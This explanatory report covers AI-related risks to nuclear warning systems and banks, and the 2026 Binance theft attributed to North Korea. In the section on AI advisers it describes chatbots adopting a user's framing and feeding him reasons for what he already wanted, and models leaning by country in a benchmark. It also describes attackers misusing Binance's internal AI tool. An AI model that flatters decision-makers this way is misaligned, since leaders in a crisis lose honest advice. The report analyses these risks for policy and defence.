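To launch another country's missile, a hacker would have to reach networks with no internet connection, obtain valid codes, and either fool several launch officers or bypass the equipment they operate. The age of some of the equipment has itself been a safeguard. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carried messages to its nuclear forces. Modern replacements are easier to maintain, but they contain more software in which someone might find a flaw.

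An agent could search a supplier's code for such flaws, but it would still need a route to the isolated network. Finding one is difficult, but Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, showed that it is possible. Even then, an intruder who can read files on one machine is far from able to produce an order that a crew will accept.

Disrupting contact with nuclear missiles is easier than causing a false launch, requires no launch codes, and could still be dangerous. In October 2010, launch officers at an air base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes because of a hardware fault, and nobody took it for an attack. During a confrontation with Russia, the same loss of contact might look like the start of an attack, and leaders might feel pressure to use their weapons while they still could.

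The same distinction between access to a military computer and control of a weapon applies to a breach of Cloud One, which became public in November 2026. Cloud One is a service through which the US Air Force runs software in commercial data centres. The Air Force also operates America's land-based nuclear missiles and nuclear bombers, so people can easily read too much into news of a break-in. An intruder in a hosting service may be able to copy or alter the data there and, depending on what he reached, might learn about staff, suppliers or maintenance, which could help him plan another attack. But launch orders travel over separate, dedicated networks, so the breach does not by itself show that anyone can enter a launch system. It is a reason to check for connections between those networks and Cloud One, and to doubt any claim that military systems are secure simply because they are military.

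### Corrupting the sensor data

An attacker could try to make the warning system report a false attack, without touching the weapons. He would have to fool the satellites and radars at the same time, with false data that agreed on the missiles' number, direction and speed. The benefit of having two kinds of sensor depends on their failing independently, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

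Suppose that the satellites wrongly report an attack on one day in 1,000, and that the radars do the same. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or once every 2,700 years. Now suppose that both sets of data pass through one computer program before anyone sees them, and that the program generates a false attack on one day in 10,000. Commanders would then see a false attack that appears confirmed about once every 27 years, a hundred times as often, even though the program makes errors only a tenth as often as either sensor.

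A similar false alert occurred in 1979. The sensors worked correctly, but false data entered the computers that fed the screens at several command posts. The protection against this is to let warning crews bypass the shared computers, look at the raw data and telephone the radar station.

AI could make the attacker's false data more convincing. In June 1980, a faulty chip caused American warning screens to show missile counts that kept changing and differed between command posts, so officers soon suspected a fault. An attacker would try to avoid such inconsistencies, and an AI model could help simulate a missile attack that looked consistent on every screen. The attacker would still have to get the data into the system, which is harder.

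The armed forces could also create the weakness themselves by using an AI system to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment. That system would then be the shared program in the calculation. It might be very good at spotting errors, and might well have recognised the 1979 data as an exercise. But officers check a system less once they get used to it being reliable, and nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train or test it on.

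### Deceiving the people who decide

Deception doesn't require access to a secret network, so it is the most plausible of these routes for a small group. It has already worked on a nuclear-armed state without AI. In November 2008, two days after gunmen began a massacre in Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, then the US secretary of state, reached the real minister, who said he had made no such call.

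In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, after reading an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat. There is no sign that Pakistan came close to using a nuclear weapon in either case, but a single hoaxer's phone call did cause its armed forces to react.

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice and produce matching video. Altman thought somebody was bound to release the voice technology. A clumsy fake video in March 2022 showed Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and he denied it almost at once. A better fake might be believed for an hour, long enough to matter in a crisis.

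Nuclear procedures guard against fake orders better than they guard against fake evidence of an enemy's plans. A fake video of a president ordering a launch would do nothing, because crews act on coded messages. Satellite data would contradict a fake video of an enemy president announcing that his missiles are in the air. A fake recording of enemy generals planning a strike for the next morning would be much harder to disprove, because sensors cannot detect intentions. The targeted government would have to rely on intelligence or on a direct line to the other government. Washington and Moscow set up such a line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled.

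Fakes also make true messages harder to believe. A leader who has just seen three convincing forgeries may dismiss a genuine offer to stand down as another fake. Procedures for checking a message through a second channel would help with both problems, and two governments can agree on them before any crisis. Human control over military decisions, the subject of a 2026 statement by Presidents Trump and Xi, would not be enough here, because the forger is trying to fool the person in control.

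### Risk without an attacker

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026 that current AI can also raise the danger of war without malicious intent. Their earlier work, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), suggests how this could happen. It applied findings about human judgement to nuclear decisions. One is psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths may feel little worse than a hundred thousand. Another is the prominence effect, in which people facing a hard choice pick the option that best serves the goal that is easiest to defend. For a president, that goal is likely to be national security, even if he sincerely says he values the lives of foreign civilians.

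An AI adviser could strengthen both tendencies. Within seconds, it can turn a confused situation into a neat page of options that lists deaths only as a number. If it adopts the user's framing, as chatbots often do, it will give him more reasons to do what he already wanted. If the other side's adviser works just as fast, each government may feel it has less time to think. An adviser might also, without its users noticing, lean one way or the other depending on the country involved, as models did in the *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

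None of this is bound to happen, because AI could make leaders more or less careful depending on how they use it. A government could instruct the same model to argue against the favoured option, list innocent explanations for an alarm, or describe what a strike would do to one family in one city. We don't know how likely the danger is, since there are no real nuclear decisions made with AI advice to study, and a war game can't reproduce the fear of being wrong. But keeping hostile users away from frontier models would leave this part of the problem unsolved, because the user here is the government itself.

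The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation co-founded by the former US senator Sam Nunn, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review. In such a review, a state examines its own weapons, warning systems and communications for ways that an accident, a false warning or an unauthorised person could lead to nuclear use. The United States completed one in 1992, which Nunn had urged and the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired. NTI argues for another because cyber attacks and new technology have since created ways for these systems to fail that the earlier reviewers could not have considered. The US Congress called for a new review in its defence legislation for 2022.

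These reviews have a practical advantage over a treaty or a law on AI companies. A government can repair its own warning system without a rival's agreement and without revealing secrets, and the repair works just as well against hackers who obey no law. It also has an obvious interest in not starting a war by mistake. But outsiders can't tell whether a secret review was thorough or whether the government acted on it. An American review also doesn't fix Russian satellites, and Americans would be among the first to suffer if Moscow believed a false alarm from them. That is why NTI asks all the nuclear powers to conduct reviews, including those that would never let a foreign inspector near their command systems.

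## Claude Mythos and the banks, 2026

Unlike a government that finds a flaw in its own missile warning system, banks often have to wait for a supplier to fix their software, because they run much the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services as everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in such software faster than people could fix them. By July, Europe's financial authorities were treating models of this kind as a threat to the whole financial system.

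### Who got the model and who did not

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's skill at security to its general skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find the faults in it. Anthropic did not train the model specifically to break into computers. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days, vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic held the model back because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

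On 7 April, Anthropic therefore released Claude Mythos only to chosen partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Most were technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

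Starting with the suppliers made sense because one fix by Microsoft protects every bank that runs Windows. But banks also have a lot of their own software, some of it decades old, which Microsoft will never check. Most banks could not use Mythos Preview to check it either.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to join Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 original partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Confirming each flaw, reporting it to the software's maker, and writing and distributing a patch (an update that closes the flaw) now took longer than finding it.

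Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Its lead over its closest rival, OpenAI, was much shorter. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks after Mythos Preview, did slightly better on the hardest cyber tasks in British government tests. OpenAI also limited access to its specialised cyber model, so attackers did not immediately gain the capabilities Anthropic had withheld.

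Defenders outside the United States had a harder time. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, reports in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that American institutions got most of the early access. Later rounds included some European institutions, but not in every EU country. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, citing American export controls that limited them to US nationals.

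Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for some American organisations after the US government approved. It also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a few vetted organisations, according to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A European bank could hardly plan its repairs around a tool that a foreign government might suddenly withdraw. The restrictions had kept the model from attackers, but also from some of the people it was supposed to help.

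There were also reports of unauthorised access to Mythos. Each new partner adds people and computers through which an outsider might get in. If each partner had a 1% chance of leaking an account in a given year (an invented figure), and the leaks were independent, 50 partners would give a 39% chance of at least one leak and 200 partners an 87% chance. But a leaked account is much less serious than theft of the model's weights, so Anthropic has a reason to accept some leaks if wider access means more software gets repaired.

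### From a software flaw to a bank run

Most attacks on banks hurt one bank and its customers. But an attack that stops many banks from paying each other, or makes people doubt their account balances, creates systemic risk, the danger that trouble at some institutions disrupts the whole financial system.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) divides cyber attacks into three kinds. An attack on confidentiality reveals secrets, such as customers' personal details. The bank may owe compensation and lose business, but it can still make payments. An attack on availability shuts down the bank's systems, so the bank can't make payments. An attack on integrity changes the bank's records, so it may no longer know how much it owes to whom. Integrity attacks may take longest to repair, because staff have to work out which records they can trust before the bank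 can safely reopen.

Suppose an attacker finds a flaw in a program that several large banks use and shuts down their payment systems. Other banks were relying on money due from them that afternoon to make their own payments. These banks may be solvent, meaning that their assets are worth more than their debts, but they are now short of liquidity, the money they can pay out at once. They delay payments to protect themselves, which leaves still more banks short. Companies miss wages and bills. Customers of unaffected banks wonder if their bank is next and withdraw their money.

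The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May 2026 that AI-enabled attacks could cause heavy funding strains, doubts about solvency and wider market disruption (Payment Expert, 2026). The British government's National Risk Register includes a worse case, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial institutions' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and many people might withdraw their money because they no longer trusted their balances.

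Depositors usually run on a troubled bank because the first to withdraw are paid in full, so a cyber attack that stops a bank from paying anyone might make a run on it less likely. Eisenbach and his colleagues doubt that this would hold for the system as a whole. Clients could still withdraw from the parts of the bank that work, and people who don't know which other banks the attackers have reached may run on healthy ones.

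Central banks deal with a shortage of liquidity by lending freely to solvent banks. But a loan doesn't repair corrupted records, and a bank whose computers are down may not be able to use it. Governments might have to declare a bank holiday to allow time for repairs, suspend rules that banks are technically unable to follow, or certify that particular banks are unaffected.

### The New York Fed's test of one lost day

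Eisenbach and his colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also tried to estimate how far the damage from one attack would spread. They call their study a "pre-mortem" because it examines the effects of a disaster before it happens. They used 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between financial institutions, which carried an average of about $2.8 trillion a day.

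In their main scenario, one of the five most active banks can receive payments for a day but cannot send any. This is realistic, because Fedwire adds incoming money to a bank's account even when the bank's own computers are down. That bank therefore accumulates money that the others need. The economists assumed that every other bank made the same payments it actually made that day, and recalculated each bank's end-of-day balance at the Fed. They counted a bank as impaired if its balance was far enough below its usual level, and they repeated the calculation across the whole year.

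On average, 6% of the other banks were impaired, but they held 38% of all bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. The figures differ so much because the largest banks mostly pay one another. The top five sent close to half of all the money on Fedwire.

The economists then varied the scenario:

| Scenario | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The attacker picks the worst date for the chosen bank | 38% more impairment than with no special knowledge |
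| Other banks hold back payments to protect themselves | Only about 1% more impairment, but withheld payments worth nearly a day's US GDP on average |
| The attack lasts five days | The total shortfall grows from $122 billion on day one to $1 trillion |
| A provider that serves several large and medium-sized banks fails, and all its clients with it | Banks holding 60% of assets are impaired |

The failure of a shared provider is the scenario most relevant to AI, because a model that searches widely used software is well suited to finding a flaw that many banks share. A bank could be affected because it uses the same supplier as its competitors, even if it made no mistake of its own.

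The economists also found that on 9% of days, a group of American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, would impair at least one of the largest banks if they all stopped making payments. Including American branches of foreign banks of the same size raised this to 72% of days. Small banks usually have fewer security staff, so if a programme gives the best defensive tools only to the biggest bank, attackers could still impair a large bank by attacking small ones.

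An impaired bank is short of cash at the end of the day but has not failed. In practice it could borrow, so the results partly show how much the Fed might have to lend. A $1 trillion shortfall equaled about a fifth of the Fed's balance sheet at the time. The data are eight years old, and banks' reserves have changed since. More importantly, the study assumes that the attack succeeds and doesn't estimate how likely that is. AI might make a successful attack more likely or let it hit more banks at once, but it would not change how money moves through Fedwire.

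### Twenty banks and one shared component

A shared supplier can make it much more likely that many banks fail at once. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a year, and the system can cope with four failures but not five. If the failures are independent, five or more banks will fail in the same year about 0.26% of the time, or once in nearly 400 years on average. If all 20 depend on one component that has a 5% chance of failing in a year, they will all fail together once in 20 years on average.

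Both cases average one failure a year, so a supervisor who checked the banks one at a time would find the two cases equally safe. The danger comes entirely from banks failing together, and even a small shared risk raises it. If each bank has a 4% risk of its own and a 1% risk from a common component, five or more will fail together about 1.1% of the time, four times as often as when all the risk is separate.

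AI could also make matters worse even if the banks shared no component. If cheaper attacks doubled each bank's separate risk from 5% to 10%, the chance of five or more failing in the same year would rise from 0.26% to 4.3%, a roughly 17-fold increase. The ESRB likewise says that financial stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. Real banks fall somewhere between these cases, and outsiders can't easily tell where. EU law makes most financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and free software that many products contain.

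### What the authorities concluded

Financial authorities broadly agree that faster and more frequent attacks are a greater danger than new kinds of attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note from the end of June, emphasises the risks from shared digital infrastructure, common service providers, and attacks too fast for people to respond to. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury said that frontier models might already exceed skilled practitioners at some cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. City AM's *IMF warns AI cyberattacks could trigger global financial crisis* reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had warned that such models could "crack the whole cyber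 risk world open".

They are less sure whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from the new models. The ESRB expects attackers to have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit more in the longer term. Banks have to test changes, keep their services running and wait for suppliers, while an attacker can try something and see if it works. Aldasoro and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, think costs may favour attackers because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in.

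They estimate that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost about $5,000 to $10,000 in computing charges. Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek might cost $50 to $100 per attempt, but the cost of a successful attack also depends on how often attempts work. To use invented success rates, if a $75 attempt works once in 100 tries and a $7,500 attempt works every time, a successful attack costs an average of $7,500 with either model. The cheaper model would also fail about 99 times first, and the bank could notice any of those attempts.

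The BIS economists also found signs that defenders were finding and fixing more flaws. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The number of critical flaws that researchers reported each day rose from about 10 in 2022–25 to almost 20 between April and mid-May 2026. The economists caution that the size of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws also affect these counts. A higher count may be good news, because many of the flaws had existed for years and developers can now fix them.

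### What they required

Most of the warnings gave banks no new legal duty. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot fine a bank, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the 2008 crisis, relies on its members to act. The European Central Bank (ECB) has much more power over the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly.

On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote to banks' chief executives. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she told each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with staff, money and deadlines assigned. The plans had to cover faster patching, better detection of intruders and checks on outside suppliers. Over a longer period, banks were to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from an attack. Buch also told them to fix without delay the problems that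 earlier inspections had found.

The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to give banks some time for this work. This was sensible, since the people who fill in the questionnaire are often the ones who should be fixing the systems. A harder problem is that the ECB holds banks fully accountable for services they buy from others. A bank can require faster repairs in its contract with a cloud company, but it can't make those repairs itself, and a small customer may not get the terms it wants.

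At the end of August, Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. In *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, Martin (2026) reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several institutions or at a supplier they share. He also stressed the ability to restore systems from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines, in case attackers have corrupted everything.

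Bailey went further than the ECB by asking for coordinated measures on how companies develop and release advanced models, because many countries still have no such measures. Release rules can delay an attacker's access to a model, while faster patching and tested backups also help against attackers who already have one.

Banks may still do too little if left to themselves. The BIS economists point out that a firm which finds a flaw in shared software bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a search costs $1 million and saves each of 20 banks $200,000. Together they would save $4 million, four times the cost, but no single bank would pay for the search. This is a good argument for joint searches, with supervisors or industry bodies dividing the cost among the banks.

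### Fraud in India and Italy

According to Martin, there was no sign by the end of August that attackers were widely exploiting the newly disclosed flaws. The harm that fraud has done to financial firms is better documented.

In November 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attackers had caused unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that handle government-linked payments. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers altered business records or the arrangements for approving payments, and the normal process then sent the money without raising an alarm. They mostly did not tamper with the payment software. CERT-In did not say how much the attackers took or who they were.

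India's national cybercrime centre has separately described attacks through unpatched software or badly configured servers. Some of the intruders used automated tools such as ARTEX. The unauthorised transactions came to several crore rupees (one crore is ten million rupees, a little over $100,000).

Thieves were abusing trusted payment processes long before they had AI. In 2016, they used false messages over Swift, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, to move more than $100 million out of the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York. According to CERT-In, AI mainly makes attacks faster. In one for-profit campaign, AI agents cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. A bank that compares its payments with its records every night might catch a theft that takes three days to prepare, but it would be too late to stop one completed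 between checks.

Other frauds deceive people instead of altering records. In Italy, criminals used a cloned voice in a fraud at the wealth-management business of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Private banking is an obvious target because clients often arrange large transfers with someone who knows them and whose voice they recognise. Outside banking, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with faked versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Altman's warning to bankers about voice checks came more than a year later.

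As with forged messages between governments, the usual protection is to confirm the request through a second channel. Before sending the money, the bank calls the person back on a number already on file, which annoys some of its best customers.

These frauds are serious for the victims but far too small to cause a financial crisis. A theft of $100 million is less than a thousandth of the $122 billion shortfall that the New York Fed economists estimated for the first day of an attack on one large bank. The frauds are better evidence that criminals can use AI against financial firms than that anyone can use it to bring down the financial system.

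### The race to patch

Banks have usually had some time between learning of a flaw and having to defend against it. A researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maker privately, and may wait as long as 90 days before going public. Attackers then used to need days or weeks to turn a description of the flaw into a working attack. The ESRB reports that frontier models can now shorten this to hours.

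The patch itself helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the update to see what the maker changed, and so where the flaw was. Anyone who has not yet installed the patch is then at greater risk than before it came out. The ESRB describes an "unpatchable" period, in which attackers can work out the flaw before a bank has finished testing the patch.

If a bank skips the tests, a patch can break the systems it is supposed to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting banks and hospitals. The ESRB cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. In July 2026 the ESRB warned that faster and more frequent patching would make such outages more likely.

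When outages followed in November 2026, US officials blamed maintenance and hurried patching rather than attackers. If they are right, AI contributed to the outages at most indirectly. Models help people find more flaws, so suppliers issue more patches and engineers install them with less testing. A law that kept frontier models from every hostile user would not prevent this, because defenders also use them to find flaws.

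Even so, a bank may be right to hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testing a patch takes five days and cuts the chance that it causes an outage from 1% to 0.1%. Once attackers have worked out the flaw, each further day without the patch carries a 0.5% chance of a break-in. If attackers need three weeks, the bank should test, because it will finish before they do. If they need one day, testing leaves the bank exposed for four days, with a 2% chance of a break-in on top of the 0.1% chance of an outage. Installing the patch immediately carries only the 1% chance of an outage, so the bank should skip the tests unless an outage would cost it more than about twice as much as a break-in.

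But a bank that installs 100 such patches a year should then expect about one outage a year instead of one every ten years. And if all 20 banks in the earlier example install the same faulty patch on the same morning, they will go down together, as they would if an attacker had hit their shared supplier.

One way around this is to install a patch in stages. A bank updates a few of its machines, watches them for an hour or two, and then updates the rest. A faulty patch stops only those few machines, and a good one still reaches most of the others the same day. This requires spare machines and a quick way to undo the update, which older banking systems often lack. Supervisors could also stagger installation across banks that use the same software, although no bank will want to be last while attackers are studying the patch.

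## The Binance theft attributed to North Korea, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange (a company through which customers buy, sell and store digital currencies). It was probably the largest theft in history. The thieves got in by deceiving Binance's engineers, so faster patching would probably not have stopped them. AI also played a part, though not the one that most warnings about AI describe. The FBI blames North Korea, which has been under UN sanctions since 2006, so the case is a fairly direct test of what rules can do about a state that ignores them.

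### From a search advert to the wallets

Binance published its first account of the theft on 3 November and expects to revise it. According to The Block (2026), the attackers began in June with an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that control its currency. While trying to install an AI coding tool, he downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. The attackers had advertised the tampered copy so that it appeared above the real one in search results, according to a person familiar with the case cited in The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers already knew what he did and who his colleagues were.

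In September a supposed recruiter contacted a second engineer through a genuine job-hunting site. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* describes a video interview with a fake personnel officer, then another over a chat app with the chief executive of a nonexistent company. The engineer downloaded a coding exercise for the second interview, and it infected his work computer with malware that Binance's security software missed.

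On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had tricked in June, who had since been given a new laptop. One of the machines had permission to install software on Binance's servers. Nine days later the attackers used that permission and stolen credentials to run a script that reached the service that approves outgoing transfers.

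TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, estimates that the attackers took most of the money in about 20 minutes, according to Fakti's *Trump doubts Pyongyangs link to Binance hack*. Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had used a feature of the Ethereum network that let them keep moving funds, and they were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer.

The attackers sent instructions to the service that uses Binance's keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers, and the service treated them as genuine. The attackers do not seem to have stolen the keys themselves. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance found no evidence of a leak.

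### What AI contributed

Binance has linked only its own AI to the theft. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*, the company listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but it did not say what the tool was or how it helped them. Companies often let an internal assistant read their code and run commands on staff computers, so an intruder who controls one employee's account may also be able to use the assistant's permissions. ITPro refers to a flaw in the tool, but a tool that worked as designed could have done the same damage if its permissions were too broad.

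Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, considers the misuse of the AI tool the new element. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* summarises his view that the other steps (an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions) did not need a language model.

Some outside analysts go further and infer that the attackers used AI themselves. Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs told Bloomberg that the group's novel techniques suggest it makes ample use of AI, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* (2026). Constantin (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed this, although her headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, states it as fact. The inference is reasonable, since a model is good at researching a target and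 writing a recruiter's messages. But it rests mostly on how skilful the attack was, and this group was skilful before it had good models. In March 2024 it used essentially the same trick as it did on Binance's engineer to begin a $308 million theft from the Japanese exchange DMM, getting someone to download a malicious script disguised as a pre-employment test, as SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack as Losses Surge* (2024) describes.

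There is no public evidence that the theft needed AI, although AI may have saved the attackers time. A law that kept hostile users away from frontier models would not have prevented the one use of AI that Binance has reported, because the tool was Binance's own. Binance could have limited what the tool could do on engineers' machines, or required a second person to approve new software on the servers that control its wallets.

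The evidence that attackers used their own AI is better for a smaller North Korean campaign, which the FBI calls FaceStealer. The hackers took over people's messaging accounts and invited their contacts to video calls. On the calls, they played recordings or deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of someone the victim knew, pretended to have technical trouble, and got the victim to install malware. The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026) puts the thefts at more than $400 million over 18 months, compared with almost 16 times as much taken from Binance in one night.

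### The attribution and the denials

On 31 October the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, specifically to activity it calls TraderTraitor. The tracing companies TRM Labs and Chainalysis had reached the same conclusion within a day of the attack, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The FBI listed 628 addresses connected with the stolen money but named no individuals and did not establish how the thieves got in.

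Outsiders can check part of this, because most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger. Infobae's *Hackers norcoreanos usan plataformas cripto poco conocidas* (2026) reports that Elliptic, a third tracing company, found that the thieves swapped coins for bitcoin and then mixed it with other people's, as they had after an earlier theft from the exchange Bybit. This similarity is circumstantial evidence, since another group could copy the routine. North Korea is probably responsible, because the FBI and several companies agree, but the companies mostly study the same ledger, so their findings are not fully independent.

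North Korea has enough skilled hackers to carry out such a theft. Defectors and researchers say it has several thousand, whom the state selects as promising students and trains at special institutions. Most of the known units belong to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's military intelligence agency, and outsiders often group several of them under the name Lazarus. TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. Chainalysis attributes 89% of reported losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to North Korea, though a single theft of $6.3 billion accounts for much of that share.

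Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the FBI's finding a "grave political provocation" on 3 November. *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that she hinted the United States was behind the theft, on the grounds that the Trump administration had said it would put confiscated cryptocurrency into a national reserve. But the American government would have reason to recover stolen money whoever had taken it, and a judge normally decides who has a legitimate claim to it.

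News outlets reported President Trump's remarks differently. Hindustan Times' *Trump says US probing North Korea's possible role* quotes him telling reporters "We don't know. We're looking at that". UNN's *Trump denied the FBI's version that North Korea was behind the attack* (2026) presents similar words as a rejection of the FBI's conclusion. Hindustan Times and Fakti both date the remarks to 30 October, the day before the FBI published its finding, so he would have been waiting for the conclusion rather than disputing it.

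Trump also said that if North Korea was responsible, he would discuss it with them. He had repeatedly invited Kim Jong-un to resume summit meetings, so he had a reason to avoid a quarrel. Even when a government is sure which state carried out an attack, it may want other things from that state.

### Three large thefts

The February 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank also involved a fake job approach, but the attackers posed as an applicant rather than a recruiter. They got into the bank's network after emailing its staff, then used Swift to send 35 orders for payment from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over the attack.

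The New York Fed made five of the payments and held back the other thirty, partly because a word in the orders happened to match the name of a ship under sanctions. A bank then queried a spelling mistake in one of the five, a $20 million payment to Sri Lanka, and the money came back. The remaining $81 million went to accounts in the Philippines and then through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. A casino operator later returned about $15 million.

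Attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that they compromised the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform Bybit relied on. They used that access to change what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved what looked like a routine transfer.

| Theft | Sum attempted | Sum that left the account | Sum lost after early recoveries and freezes | How the attackers got approval |
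|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million | $101 million | about $66 million | False payment orders through Swift |
| Bybit, 2025 | No larger sum known | about $1.5 billion | about $1.4 billion | Staff approved a disguised transfer |
| Binance, 2026 | No larger sum known | about $6.3 billion | about $3.45 billion | Instructions to the approval service |

In Bangladesh the thieves lost about 93% of what they tried to take, although the bank's own defences had failed as completely as Binance's. The difference came after the money started to move, because a payment between banks usually passes through other institutions, each of which can delay it, question it or try to recover it. This is slow and annoying for honest customers, but a thief has to fool several organisations.

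Anyone who can produce a valid approval can send an exchange's bitcoin to anyone, and no bank can cancel the transfer once the network's computers have confirmed it. An exchange also has to keep a lot of currency in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, because customers expect to withdraw at any hour. It can keep the rest offline and delay large transfers, but both measures make its service slower than its competitors'.

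Stablecoins are an exception. A company issues these digital coins, promises to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and can block them at a particular address. Tether issues the largest, USDT, and Circle issues USDC. USDT and USDC made up most of the $2.85 billion that the authorities and companies froze after the Binance theft, according to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*.

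Bybit had lost mainly ether, the Ethereum network's currency, which has no issuer that could freeze it. Two months after that theft, Bybit's chief executive said that only about 4% of the money was frozen. The figure for Binance was 45%. The police and companies may have become faster since then, but much of the improvement probably came from the kind of coins that Binance held.

Binance set aside $6.34 billion of its own money to cover the loss, so its customers did not have to bear it. A smaller exchange might have gone bankrupt.

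### The sanctions North Korea already ignores

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test and three years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The council later banned North Korea's exports of coal, textiles and seafood, limited its oil imports and told other governments to send North Korean workers home. As a UN member, North Korea is legally bound by the council's order to give up its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, but it has kept building them.

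In practice, the sanctions work when shipping companies turn down cargo and banks refuse transfers because their own governments would punish them for accepting. Someone therefore has to find out which ships and front companies are breaking the rules. A UN panel of experts did this from 2009 and published its findings. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

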